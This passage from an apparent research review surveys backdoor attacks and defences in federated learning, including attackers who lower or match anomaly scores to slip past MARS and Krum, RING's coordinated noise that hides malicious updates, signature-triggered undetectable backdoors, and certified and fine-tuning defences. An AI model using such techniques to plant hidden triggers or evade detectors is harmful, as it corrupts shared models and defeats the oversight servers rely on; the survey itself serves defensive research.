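Because MARS skips the fully connected layers, it accepted every attacker and rejected every honest client when the attackers changed only the final layer. The attackers had probably left the inspected layers unchanged, which gave them lower energies there than clients who had trained normally. The backdoor failed, however, with a success rate of 9.9%. The attack became effective only when the attackers also changed several earlier blocks of layers, and MARS then caught every malicious update.

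### An attacker who lowers the energy

Wan and colleagues also tested attackers who know that the server uses MARS. These attackers add a penalty to their loss, with weight $\lambda$, for total backdoor energy. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. MARS* is a variant that accepts the larger group instead of the group with lower energies.

| $\lambda$ | Attack success, MARS | Clean accuracy, MARS | Honest updates rejected, MARS | Attack success, MARS* |
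| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 9.75% | 85.18% | 0% | 9.44% |
| 0.01 | 9.57% | 85.26% | 0% | 9.76% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 10.00% | 97.50% | 9.30% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.00% | 99.38% | 9.31% |

With the two larger weights, the attackers' energies fell below those of honest clients. MARS then accepted every attacker and rejected almost everyone else.

Clean accuracy fell to 10% when the attack reached a 100% success rate, so the model had probably started assigning every image to the target class. Any developer would notice this. The experiment shows that attackers can turn the selection rule against honest clients, but not that they can do this while keeping the backdoor usable. Weights between 0.01 and 0.05 might allow both, but Wan and colleagues report no results for that range.

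MARS* still works because the attackers' energies differ from the honest clients', though they are now lower rather than higher. The server can separate the two groups and keep the larger one, but this requires an honest majority, an assumption the original MARS was designed to avoid. Wan and colleagues report that MARS caught every attacker even when 95% of clients were malicious. That result comes from the original rule, which fails against attackers who lower their energy enough, so neither version protects against a majority of adaptive attackers.

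How much this matters depends on the number of clients in each round. If 20% of all clients are malicious and the server picks 20 clients at random, attackers will form a majority less than once in a thousand rounds. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) considered a harder case in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, with 35% of 500 clients malicious and only five clients in each round. Attackers then have a majority in about 23% of rounds.

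For such rounds, Zizzo and colleagues test the combined model instead of comparing clients. Their server calculates whether any change up to a certain size could alter the model's label for a clean image. If the results differ too much from the previous round's, the server discards the new model. On MNIST, it ruled out such a change for 91.4% of images with an honestly trained model and for none with a backdoored one. When attackers trained the model to match the honest results on the server's images, the backdoor disappeared.

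That test checks for the backdoor more directly than MARS's estimate does, but it covers only triggers that change each pixel slightly. It also needs clean data and clients who train the model to resist small distortions. The attackers did better with another kind of hidden weakness, which could survive the training needed to match the server's measurements.

Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack that could be more serious for both versions of MARS. Wan's attackers minimise their energy, which leaves them noticeably below the honest clients. Fenaux's attackers would instead match the honest energies and spread the backdoor over more parameters, so that the top 5% of neurons don't stand out. If the two groups are similar enough, the server accepts everyone, and trusting the larger group doesn't help.

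Fenaux and colleagues did not run this attack. They expect it to work because similar attacks defeated Krum and Multi-Metrics. The prediction is reasonable, but camouflage sometimes leaves a backdoor that barely works, and matching the energies could have the same effect. A real attacker, who couldn't see the honest models, would also have to estimate their energies from local data.

### Theoretical limits on finding backdoors

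Two theoretical results suggest that no practical test can find every backdoor. Wang and colleagues gave the first in the 2020 paper that introduced backdoors on rare inputs. They ask whether a ReLU network has a backdoor, meaning an input on which its output differs from that of a function that gives the correct outputs.

They prove that this problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. A network can encode the conditions and behave differently only on a combination that satisfies them all, so finding out whether such an input exists solves the 3-SAT problem. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all large cases quickly.

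Wang and colleagues also show that someone can build a network whose backdoor occupies a tiny part of the input space. Searches that start from ordinary inputs and gradually adjust them, as FLIP's does, will almost certainly miss it.

These worst-case results show that some networks have backdoors that are very hard to find, but the backdoors attackers plant in practice may be easier to find. A server may also be able to recognise a malicious submission by comparing it with the others, without finding the trigger or proving that the rest are clean.

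The second result is by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They assume that someone pays an outside company to train a classifier, and that the company is dishonest. They describe two kinds of backdoor:

- **Undetectable by running the model.** The company adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the output if it finds one. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered and original models differ. This works for any classifier, provided that the signatures are secure.
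- **Undetectable even with access to the parameters.** The company secretly chooses the random numbers used to build the model, then trains it in the normal way. The proof covers certain simple models that keep these random numbers fixed, and it relies on the assumed difficulty of particular mathematical problems.

The first kind would defeat any defence that checks only the model's outputs, including BaFFLe's votes. But an attacker would have to fit the signature check into a network whose structure the server has chosen, and the check would have to survive averaging with other clients' updates. The server can also examine the parameters, where the check may be visible. The second kind is even harder to use in federated learning, because the server normally chooses the initial random numbers and honest clients keep changing the parameters afterwards.

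Neither paper proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in one client's update to a deep network. But if an attacker could, comparing many clients' updates wouldn't necessarily expose it. If a malicious update is indistinguishable from an honest one even to an observer who can produce honest updates at will, receiving more honest updates doesn't help, because the observer could already produce as many as needed for comparison. A federated learning server is usually worse off than this observer, because it doesn't have the clients' data and can't produce typical honest updates itself.

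## 2021 to 2026: limiting and removing backdoors without finding the attacker

A server that cannot tell which updates are malicious can still limit their effect. It can set up training so that a small number of clients provably cannot change the model's predictions. Or it can assume that the finished model contains a backdoor and retrain the model to remove it.

### CRFL: noise with a guarantee

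A certified defence comes with a proof that a prediction will stay the same under any attack of a specified kind and size. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, developed one for backdoors. Three of them had also worked on the distributed backdoor attack. Their defence works like this:

1. After averaging the updates in each round, the server measures the length of the whole model, treating all its parameters as one arrow, and shortens it if it exceeds a maximum $\rho_t$. Ordinary norm clipping shortens each client's update instead.
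2. The server adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients.
3. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 copies of the clipped model and adds different noise to each. The copies vote on every input, and the server gives no answer if the vote is too close. Xie and colleagues call this parameter smoothing.

The noise hides small differences between models. Let $w$ be the model that honest training would have produced and $w'$ the model after an attack. The noisy copies of each form a cloud around it. If the attack moved the model by much less than $\sigma$, the two clouds overlap almost completely, so a clear majority in one is also a majority in the other. Let $p_A$ be the share of copies that vote for the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. The prediction is the same for both models if

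$$\|w'-w\| < \sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)} .$$

Suppose 759 of the 1,000 copies read a digit as 7 and 41 read it as 1. After an allowance for sampling error, $p_A$ is at least 0.70 and $p_B$ at most 0.10. With $\sigma = 0.01$, as in the paper's experiments, the prediction is safe if the attack moved the model by less than 0.008.

Xie and colleagues then calculate how far triggered training images can move the model. This gives a certified radius, the largest trigger for which the guarantee holds. The size of a trigger, $\|\delta\|$, is the Euclidean norm of the change it makes to an image. For a single attacker, the guarantee is that the prediction doesn't change if

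$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,s}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}{\prod_t \big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma)-1\big)}} .$$

$L$ limits how much a change in the data can alter a training step. The attacker's strength, $s$, is found by multiplying together the attacker's weight in the average, the scaling of the update, the number and size of the training steps, and the share of images with the trigger. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below $x$. The product in the formula covers the honest rounds after the attack.

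In their standard MNIST experiment, one client among 20 scales its update tenfold and puts the trigger on 5% of its images. If all clients have equal weight, $s$ is 0.00075 and $L$ is about 4.1. With the votes in the example above, the radius is about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee would cover turning one black pixel white, a change of length 1, but not turning a two-by-two black square white, a change of length 2. The trigger in the experiments had a length of only 0.1.

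The product in the formula is meant to reflect how honest training gradually weakens a backdoor. Each factor is below 1, so the radius should grow with every honest round. It didn't grow in the experiments, which Xie and colleagues attribute to numerical issues. But $\rho_t/\sigma$ was over 200, and at that ratio each factor is practically 1 even without rounding error. Even a ratio of 3 would extend the radius by only about 14% over 100 rounds, and the noise vector would then be about 30 times as long as the model's parameter vector.

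### What CRFL's guarantee assumes

Xie and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a given size. They present these results only as graphs. More noise during training increased the radii but lowered the accuracy, and stronger attacks reduced the radii.

RFA, the geometric median rule, gave much larger radii than averaging because it assigned the attackers very little weight. An attacker who disguises the update well enough to receive an ordinary weight would remove that advantage.

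The proof makes several assumptions that a real attacker need not respect:

- All attackers use model replacement, in the same round, and only once. Xie and colleagues suggest how to extend the proof to attacks at regular intervals.
- The loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley rather than many. This holds for the logistic regression in their experiments, which has one layer of weights, but not for deep networks.
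- The server knows how many attackers there are and how strong each is, because it needs these numbers to calculate the radius.

The value of $L$ in the experiments also accounts for changes to the images but not to the labels, although the attackers changed both. The calculated radius therefore certifies robustness to the trigger pattern but not to the false labels.

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) tested CRFL against a more persistent attack by clients who didn't know the server's rule. CRFL could not certify any test input for triggers longer than 0.0035. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is less than the smallest possible change to one pixel in an ordinary digital image (1/255, or about 0.0039). The certificate therefore ruled out almost nothing, although this doesn't prove that the backdoor worked.

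*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* adjusted the noise without regard to the proof, tested it against its own attack, F3BA, and found the same trade-off between protection and accuracy.

### FLCert: separate models that vote

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *FLCert* that a single malicious client can escape CRFL's guarantee by changing its data by more than the proof allows or by choosing a different attack. Their own guarantee holds whatever the malicious clients do, as long as their number stays within a limit.

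The server divides the clients into separate groups and trains one model with each group. All the models then vote on how to classify each input. A malicious client can at worst take over its own group's model, which changes one vote. The server assigns each client to a group using its user ID, which the client cannot change after registering, so attackers can't choose their group.

Suppose 100 clients form ten groups, and the ten models vote on a photograph of a car. Seven vote for "car", two for "truck" and one for "bird". Each malicious client can at most move one vote from "car" to "truck":

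| Malicious clients, each in a different group | Car | Truck | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 2 | car |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | car |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | car |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | truck |

The prediction is safe against two malicious clients, whatever updates they send. In general, if $n_y$ models vote for the winner and $n_z$ for the runner-up, the number of malicious clients the vote can withstand is

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

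where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Cao and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about how each group trains its model.

An older version of the method, from *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), draws each group at random from all the clients, so groups can overlap. With 100 clients, there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten, so the server trains a model for only a sample of them and estimates how the rest would vote. The method's guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong.

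On MNIST, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, Cao and colleagues certified an accuracy of 81% against 100 malicious clients, meaning that at least 81% of test images would receive the correct label whatever those clients did. An image counts towards this figure only if the correct label leads by at least 200 votes.

Each of these 500 models was trained on data from about two clients, or 120 images. That is enough to recognise many handwritten digits but probably too little for a harder task. Fewer groups would give each model more data but tolerate fewer attackers. Training needn't require more computation from each client than usual, because a client needs to train only one model and a small group may need fewer rounds. But every prediction requires running all 500 models, which would be a burden on a phone.

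### What neither certificate covers

Both certificates guarantee that an attack won't change a prediction, but not that the prediction is right. They don't protect against triggers that already fool a clean model, such as the optimised ones Dao and colleagues tested.

FLCert is also weak on rare natural inputs. Its protection depends on a clear majority among its models, and models trained on few clients will probably disagree about an unusual aeroplane or an old style of handwriting. Wang's backdoors target such inputs, so FLCert can have high certified accuracy over a whole test set and still give almost no protection for the inputs an attacker cares about.

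FLCert's limit also applies to the number of malicious clients rather than the number of people controlling them. If fake clients made up about 20% of the total, as in DarkFed, there would be about 200 among the 1,000 clients in the MNIST experiment, and an image would need a lead of 400 votes out of 500 to be certified. Neither certificate covers an attacker who exceeds its limits, and a server usually cannot tell whether this has happened.

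### Retraining on trusted data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. If the server has trusted, clean images, it can fine-tune the shared model on them to try to erase a backdoor. Training on these images does not reinforce the link between the trigger and the target, so the link may weaken as the parameters change.

A strong backdoor can survive fine-tuning on trusted images because this training only corrects errors on those images. A backdoored model already labels them correctly, so the training doesn't target the parameters that carry the backdoor, and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect.

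Suppose a model's score for "car" exceeds its score for "bird" by 4 on a typical photograph of a car, and a trigger adds 6 to the score for "bird". If fine-tuning halves the trigger's effect, it adds only 3 and the backdoor stops working. If the trigger originally adds 10, halving leaves 5, and the model still classifies the photograph as "bird". The attack success rate can therefore stay near 100% even though the backdoor is much weaker. More aggressive fine-tuning would weaken it further but would also damage what the model learned from the clients' data.

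Fenaux and colleagues built on super-fine-tuning, a 2022 method that repeatedly raises and lowers the size of the training steps. The method had worked on models trained in one place, but on federated models it destroyed accuracy without removing the backdoor. They fixed this by limiting the length of the gradient, the correction computed at each step.

With one malicious client out of 20 and 2,000 trusted images, some limits removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. With eight malicious clients, none of the limits tested removed it. Even with one attacker, a stricter limit used in the main comparison left a patch backdoor with a success rate of 87.5%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate, so can't use it to choose the limit.

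### The gap between two defences

Hammer and Anvil, the approach that Fenaux and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, combines fine-tuning with a defence that acts during training. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Their argument has two parts:

- Outlier checks and limits on influence work better as the deviation grows, so above some level $\delta_1$ they stop every backdoor.
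- Fine-tuning works better as the deviation shrinks, so below some level $\delta_2$ it removes every backdoor.

An attacker can then succeed only with a deviation between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. If the training defence stops deviations above 4 and fine-tuning removes those below 3, the attacker needs one between 3 and 4. If better fine-tuning removes those below 5, no deviation will work.

Fenaux and colleagues criticise earlier work for combining defences that cover the same range of attacks. In their view, FLAME's filter, clipping and noise leave it open to small deviations by many clients, which would explain why it failed against nine malicious clients out of 20 in the MESAS experiments.

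They claim that the combination must succeed against any attack if the server chooses the right settings. However, they don't calculate either level, so the theory doesn't show that the gap closes without harming the model too much. Sufficiently drastic retraining will remove any backdoor, as they acknowledge, but it also discards the clients' contributions. Experiments are needed to find out whether useful settings exist.

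### An attacker who sees every honest update

The test uses an attacker who knows the server's rule and settings and sees every honest update before choosing its own. The attacker looks for the update that pushes the model furthest towards the backdoor while still passing the server's rule.

Against Krum, the attacker mixes a malicious update with the average of the honest ones until Krum selects the result. Like the attack in "A Little Is Enough", this exploits the fact that no real client's update lies near the honest average. With one malicious client, Krum selected the mixture in every round, even though the malicious update made up 40% to 60% of it.

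The attack also made the model better at its ordinary task, because the attacker's mixture contains the average of all the honest updates, whereas Krum normally uses only one. Clean accuracy was 80.2% with one such attacker, compared with 69.7% when Krum blocked an ordinary patch attack, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have preferred the backdoored model.

Clipping was easier to beat because the attacker only had to send an update of the maximum allowed length. With eight malicious clients, lower limits delayed the backdoor but never prevented it, and they reduced clean accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

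Fenaux and colleagues also attacked median of means, which averages the clients' updates in random groups and then takes the median of the group averages for each parameter. One malicious client could not shift the medians enough, but two could. The effect on any one parameter was small, but the attackers pushed all the parameters in a useful direction at once. Repeating the random grouping ten times and averaging the results didn't help the defence.

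The table gives the number of malicious clients, out of 20, that broke each defence on CIFAR-10. A defence counts as broken if the attack success rate exceeds 50%.

| Defence | Malicious clients |
| --- | --- |
| Krum | 1 |
| Norm clipping | 1 |
| FLAME | 2 |
| Median of means | 2 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 |

The experiments used one, two, four or eight malicious clients, so Multi-Metrics might fail against three. The ranking also depends on how well each attack suits the defence it targets, and a better attack on Multi-Metrics could need fewer clients.

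Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but ran them against only seven. They predict that the other six, including MARS and MASA, would fail. They also expect MESAS to fail, because its design resembles Krum's, but they could not test it because its code is not public.

### How the combinations performed

The 2025 version of the paper compares several training defences, each followed by fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, with eight malicious clients and a patch trigger, every attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

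| Defence during training | Attack success, 2,000 trusted images | Clean accuracy, 2,000 | Attack success, 500 trusted images | Clean accuracy, 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.7% | 82.2% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| Krum | 36.3% | 76.0% | 20.2% | 63.4% |
| Norm clipping | 84.0% | 84.0% | 19.7% | 68.1% |
| Median of means | 90.8% | 81.8% | 73.4% | 72.8% |

With 2,000 images, only the combination with Krum brought the backdoor's success rate below 50%, and it did so for every number of attackers and both kinds of trigger that Fenaux and colleagues tried. Krum alone was useless against these attacks, but it probably helped by keeping the attackers close to the honest average, whereas clipping left them free to choose any direction.

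Surprisingly, the backdoors were weaker after fine-tuning on 500 images than on 2,000. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits the smaller set and overwrites more of what it had learned. They also allowed larger gradients in the runs with 500 images, which could have the same effect. In a separate test of the Krum combination, with between 100 and 5,000 images, the backdoors tended to be weaker with more images, although the results varied a lot between runs.

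In the 2026 revision, three combined defences withstood eight malicious clients, with attack success rates of 13.66%, 26.87% and 35.51%. The defended models' accuracy on clean images was between 74.86% and 79.56%, compared with 84.64% for the undefended model, so they made between a third and two-thirds more errors on those images.

The backdoors were not gone either. All three results count as successful defences under the 50% threshold, but the attack success rate was only 3% to 4% when Krum kept a patch backdoor out of the model. At 35.51%, a trigger would still work about once in three attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

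Krum combined with fine-tuning also worked in two other settings. With uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), it kept attack success below 50% and clean accuracy between 72.6% and 74.3%. On MNIST, attack success was at most 23.9%, and fine-tuning lowered accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

### Does deviation decide the outcome?

The experiments with older attacks fit the theory badly. Fenaux and colleagues classify model replacement as an attack with a large deviation and Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack designed to make backdoors last, as one with a small deviation. Krum should therefore stop model replacement, and fine-tuning should remove Neurotoxin's backdoor. The success rates with a patch trigger show the reverse:

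| Attack | Krum alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model replacement | 100% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 4.2% | 99.0% | 4.2% |

The combination handled both attacks, so the two defences complement each other. But which defence worked must have depended on something other than the deviation in one round. One possibility is that small changes accumulate over many rounds, as in the arithmetic behind "A Little Is Enough", into a backdoor that is hard to remove from the finished model. Model replacement under Krum also reduced clean accuracy to 10% before fine-tuning, so a developer would have noticed that attack anyway.

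This matters for the main results, because Fenaux and colleagues assume that their attacks are the strongest possible against the combination. They reason that an attacker should use the largest deviation that the training defence accepts, since larger deviations are harder to remove. If the size of the deviation doesn't determine how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning, an attack with a smaller deviation but a more durable backdoor could be stronger.

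The Forget-Me-Not attack trains a backdoor to survive super-fine-tuning. In a federated system with eight malicious clients and no other defence, fine-tuning still reduced the attack's success rate from 95.5% to 35.7%. A harder test of Hammer and Anvil would use an attacker who gets past Krum while also training the backdoor to survive fine-tuning.

### The price of trusted data

The server had 2,000 images, which was 4% of the training set and almost as many as the 2,400 each client had. In a system with millions of phones, 4% of the data would be an enormous collection, though a fixed number of images might be enough however many clients there are. The experiments don't settle this, because they cover only 20 clients and two datasets of small images.

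On MNIST, a model trained on the trusted images alone reached 94.7% accuracy, while the worst defended federated model reached 97.4%. Federated learning still helped, but by less than three percentage points.

The trusted images also came from the same pool as the clients' data, so they represented the task well. A company would have to collect its own trusted data, and might miss the unusual examples that made federated learning worthwhile. Fine-tuning could then erase what the model learned from those examples, just as it can erase a backdoor, because nothing in the trusted data helps to preserve either.

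## From experiments to deployed systems

Most of the detectors described so far compare individual updates, but a deployed system may use secure aggregation, which protects users' privacy by showing the server only the sum of the updates. This does not weaken a backdoor, because the sum is unchanged, and it prevents the server from finding out which client sent the backdoored update.

### What a server can check without seeing updates

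The random numbers that mask the updates come from a huge range, and totals wrap around like the hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely. The server can't tell an update value of 3 from one of 3,000, so model replacement, which depends on an oversized update, becomes easy again.

In principle, the clients could run Krum or a median inside an encrypted computation, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, consider this prohibitively expensive. They limit the length of updates instead, because each client can prove separately that it has obeyed the limit. Their system works roughly like this:

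1. Each client commits to the numbers in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the number, and the client can't change the number afterwards.
2. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden numbers obey the limit without revealing anything else about them.
3. The server checks the proofs and adds up the masked updates. The commitments can be added too, so the server can confirm that the clients sent the numbers they committed to.

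The limit can apply to the Euclidean norm or to each number separately. A limit on each number can still allow a large norm, because tiny changes to millions of parameters add up.

Lycklama and colleagues tested norm limits on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, and on CIFAR-10, with 40. Without a limit, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round. Limits of 4 on the digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented this, even against three attacks designed to work under norm limits. When the attacker took part in every round, the digits needed a limit of 1, which hardly affected clean accuracy. But these backdoors targeted inputs that the researchers class as common, such as ordinary 7s. The limits were much less effective on rare inputs, such as the Southwest planes, as Wang's experiments with norm clipping had suggested.

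A norm proof doesn't reveal an update's direction, so the server still accepts small malicious changes. The server can combine the proofs with defences that need only the shared model, such as BaFFLe's votes or fine-tuning on trusted data.

### Privacy noise as cover for attackers

Some systems use differential privacy alongside secure aggregation or in place of it. Each client limits how much any training example can affect its update, then adds random noise to the update before sending it. Because noise also weakens backdoors, researchers had recommended it as a defence. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) that it can also hide malicious updates from detectors.

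Suppose two malicious clients have identical updates of length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1. Each then adds its own random noise of length 5. In a model with many parameters, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity falls to about 1/26, or 0.04. Pairs of honest clients also have similarities near zero, so the server can no longer use this measure to pick out the malicious pair.

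The required noise weakens an attacker's backdoor, but an attacker who skips it is easier to detect because the honest updates are noisy. In the RING attack, malicious clients coordinate their updates so that each one looks noisy but the backdoor remains strong in the combined model. They don't need to know which defence the server uses.

Li and colleagues tested RING on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the Sentiment140 tweets, normally with 6 malicious clients among the 30 in each round. The six defences were DeepSight, Multi-Krum, FLAME, MESAS, FreqFed and FLShield. FreqFed groups updates by their frequency components, and FLShield has clients test the submitted models. RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the required noise and 51.9% for those who skipped it. The table gives the results on MNIST.

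| Defence | Required noise, 6 attackers | No noise, 6 attackers | RING, 6 attackers | RING, 2 attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| FLAME | 69% | 11% | 100% | 83% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% | 4% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% | 91% |

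MESAS stopped RING when there were only two attackers, but clean accuracy was just 52.6%. It failed against six attackers who added no noise, which is surprising given its earlier results. MESAS's code is not public, so Li and colleagues presumably wrote their own version, which may explain some of the difference.

The results on tweets are less informative than those on images because the model had to choose between two labels and was right only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing. RING also needs enough noise to hide in. With weaker privacy noise on MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed reduced its success rate to 11–14%.

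None of the countermeasures they considered was free:

- **Discarding updates at random.** This reduced RING's success only slightly and harmed clean accuracy more.
- **Setting a deadline.** Malicious clients need time to coordinate. In one illustrative estimate, an honest client finishes in about 5.9 seconds and a malicious one in 6.7. A six-second deadline would separate them only if all honest clients had equally fast devices and connections.
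- **Adding noise at the server.** Strong noise reduced RING's success on MNIST from 99.9% to 42.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.
- **Reducing the clients' noise.** This makes malicious updates easier to detect but weakens the privacy protection that the noise was meant to provide.

RING matters most when the server can see individual updates. Under secure aggregation, the server can't inspect them, so an attacker has little need to disguise malicious ones.

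### The case that the threat is overstated

Many of these experiments give the attacker between 10% and 45% of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such shares are unrealistic for networks of phones. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control about 250 million phones. The paper puts the practical maximum at about 0.1% for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% for those who manipulate training, because they must break into each device.

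Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at the paper's estimate of about $25 each. The attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and keep the malicious code compatible with a changing app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with this access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. They assume that the operator can block large numbers of fake accounts, and doing so would also stop attacks like DarkFed.

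The experiments tested attacks that reduce overall accuracy, not backdoors. The table shows the accuracy measured under plain averaging with no attack. The FEMNIST dataset contains handwritten characters, and the Purchase dataset contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
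| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call averaging "highly robust" on this evidence, although losing ten percentage points of accuracy to an attacker who controls one client in ten thousand seems serious. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with robust rules such as norm clipping, even an attacker who controlled 1% of clients could lower accuracy by only less than one point in most settings.

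Backdoor attackers also face the cost of compromising phones, but the accuracy results may not apply to them, because honest training corrects a general loss of accuracy more readily than it removes a backdoor on rare inputs. Wang's backdoors worked even when a malicious client took part only once every hundred rounds.

Neither side of this argument uses evidence from observed attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their ranges from surveys and discussions with experts, and the attack results come from simulated federations. Even if few attacks were reported, that would be weak evidence of safety, because a good backdoor doesn't change a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

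### Phones and hospitals

The number of attackers in a round depends on both their share of all clients and how the server picks participants. Suppose 0.1% of a million phones are malicious and the server picks 100 at random. The expected number of attackers is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\% .$$

If one of ten hospitals is malicious and all ten take part in every round, there is always exactly one attacker.

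| | A million phones | Ten hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious clients | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected attackers per round | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rounds with at least one attacker | 9.5% | 100% |
| Rounds with two or more | 0.5% | 0% |
| Attackers' average share of the updates | 0.1% | 10% |
| How often a given attacker takes part | Once in 10,000 rounds | Every round |

Attacks that need several malicious clients in one round, including RING, are difficult to carry out on the phone network. An attacker who learns from feedback would have to combine observations from many phones, because each phone rarely receives the current model. But filters that always reject at least one client also do badly here, because nine rounds out of ten contain no attacker and the filters then reject honest clients.

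The hospital attacker has a hundred times as much influence on average and sees every new model. It could search for the server's acceptance threshold in ten rounds, which would take years with one phone. FoolsGold would have no accomplices to detect. FLCert could put each hospital in its own group, but then each would train alone, which removes the reason for a federation.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect on overall accuracy in federations of up to 100 organisations. They thought model poisoning was unlikely because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software. Contracts may deter a hospital from attacking its partners, but an intruder could still take over the hospital's computers, and would need to compromise only one organisation rather than 100,000 phones.

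### The same attacks under common conditions

Dao and colleagues tested many attacks and defences under the same settings, with clients selected at random. On CIFAR-10, the attacker controlled 10 of 100 clients, and the server picked 10 in each round. This 10% share is a hundred times Shejwalkar's maximum for data poisoning, so we can learn little about phones from the results. But on average one of the ten clients in each round is malicious, which gives the attacker about the same influence as the malicious hospital.

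The attackers started with a trained model and attacked for 300 rounds. The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds. A3FL and IBA both optimise the trigger against the model.

| Defence | Patch | Rare natural images | A3FL | IBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
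| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |

No defence worked well against every attack. The researchers gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. Under RLR, the average attack success rate was low, but it peaked at 100% for every kind of trigger. IBA's results overstate the effect of poisoning, since its optimised trigger can often fool even a clean model.

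The patch attack was more successful with FLAME than with no defence. In rounds with attackers, only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious. About 15% of the clients in those rounds were malicious, so rejecting clients at random would have worked better.

The ranking changed when all the malicious clients attacked together in a single round with scaled-up updates. The patch's success rate was then 0% with norm clipping, 0.8% with the trimmed mean and 75.8% with Krum. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum failed because the scaled updates, though far from the honest ones, were close to each other. Results also depended on the dataset. On handwritten characters, the repeated patch attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time against Krum, but a backdoor on rare inputs succeeded 96.5% of the time.

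Some published results also depended on mistakes in the code. Dao and colleagues found that 3DFed's code miscalculated distances in its version of DeepSight, making the defence much worse at detecting malicious updates. A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became significantly weaker after the researchers corrected this. Most attacks added the trigger after the program had rescaled the image's pixel values, but a real attacker has to add it to the original image.

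The original distributed backdoor experiments guaranteed attackers a place in every round when testing repeated attacks on images. Lian and colleagues found that most later studies in that line of research pick clients at random, so the complaint that experiments guarantee attackers a place is partly out of date. Most of these studies report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many take part. Twelve of the 19 studies don't measure how long the backdoor lasts after the attack stops.

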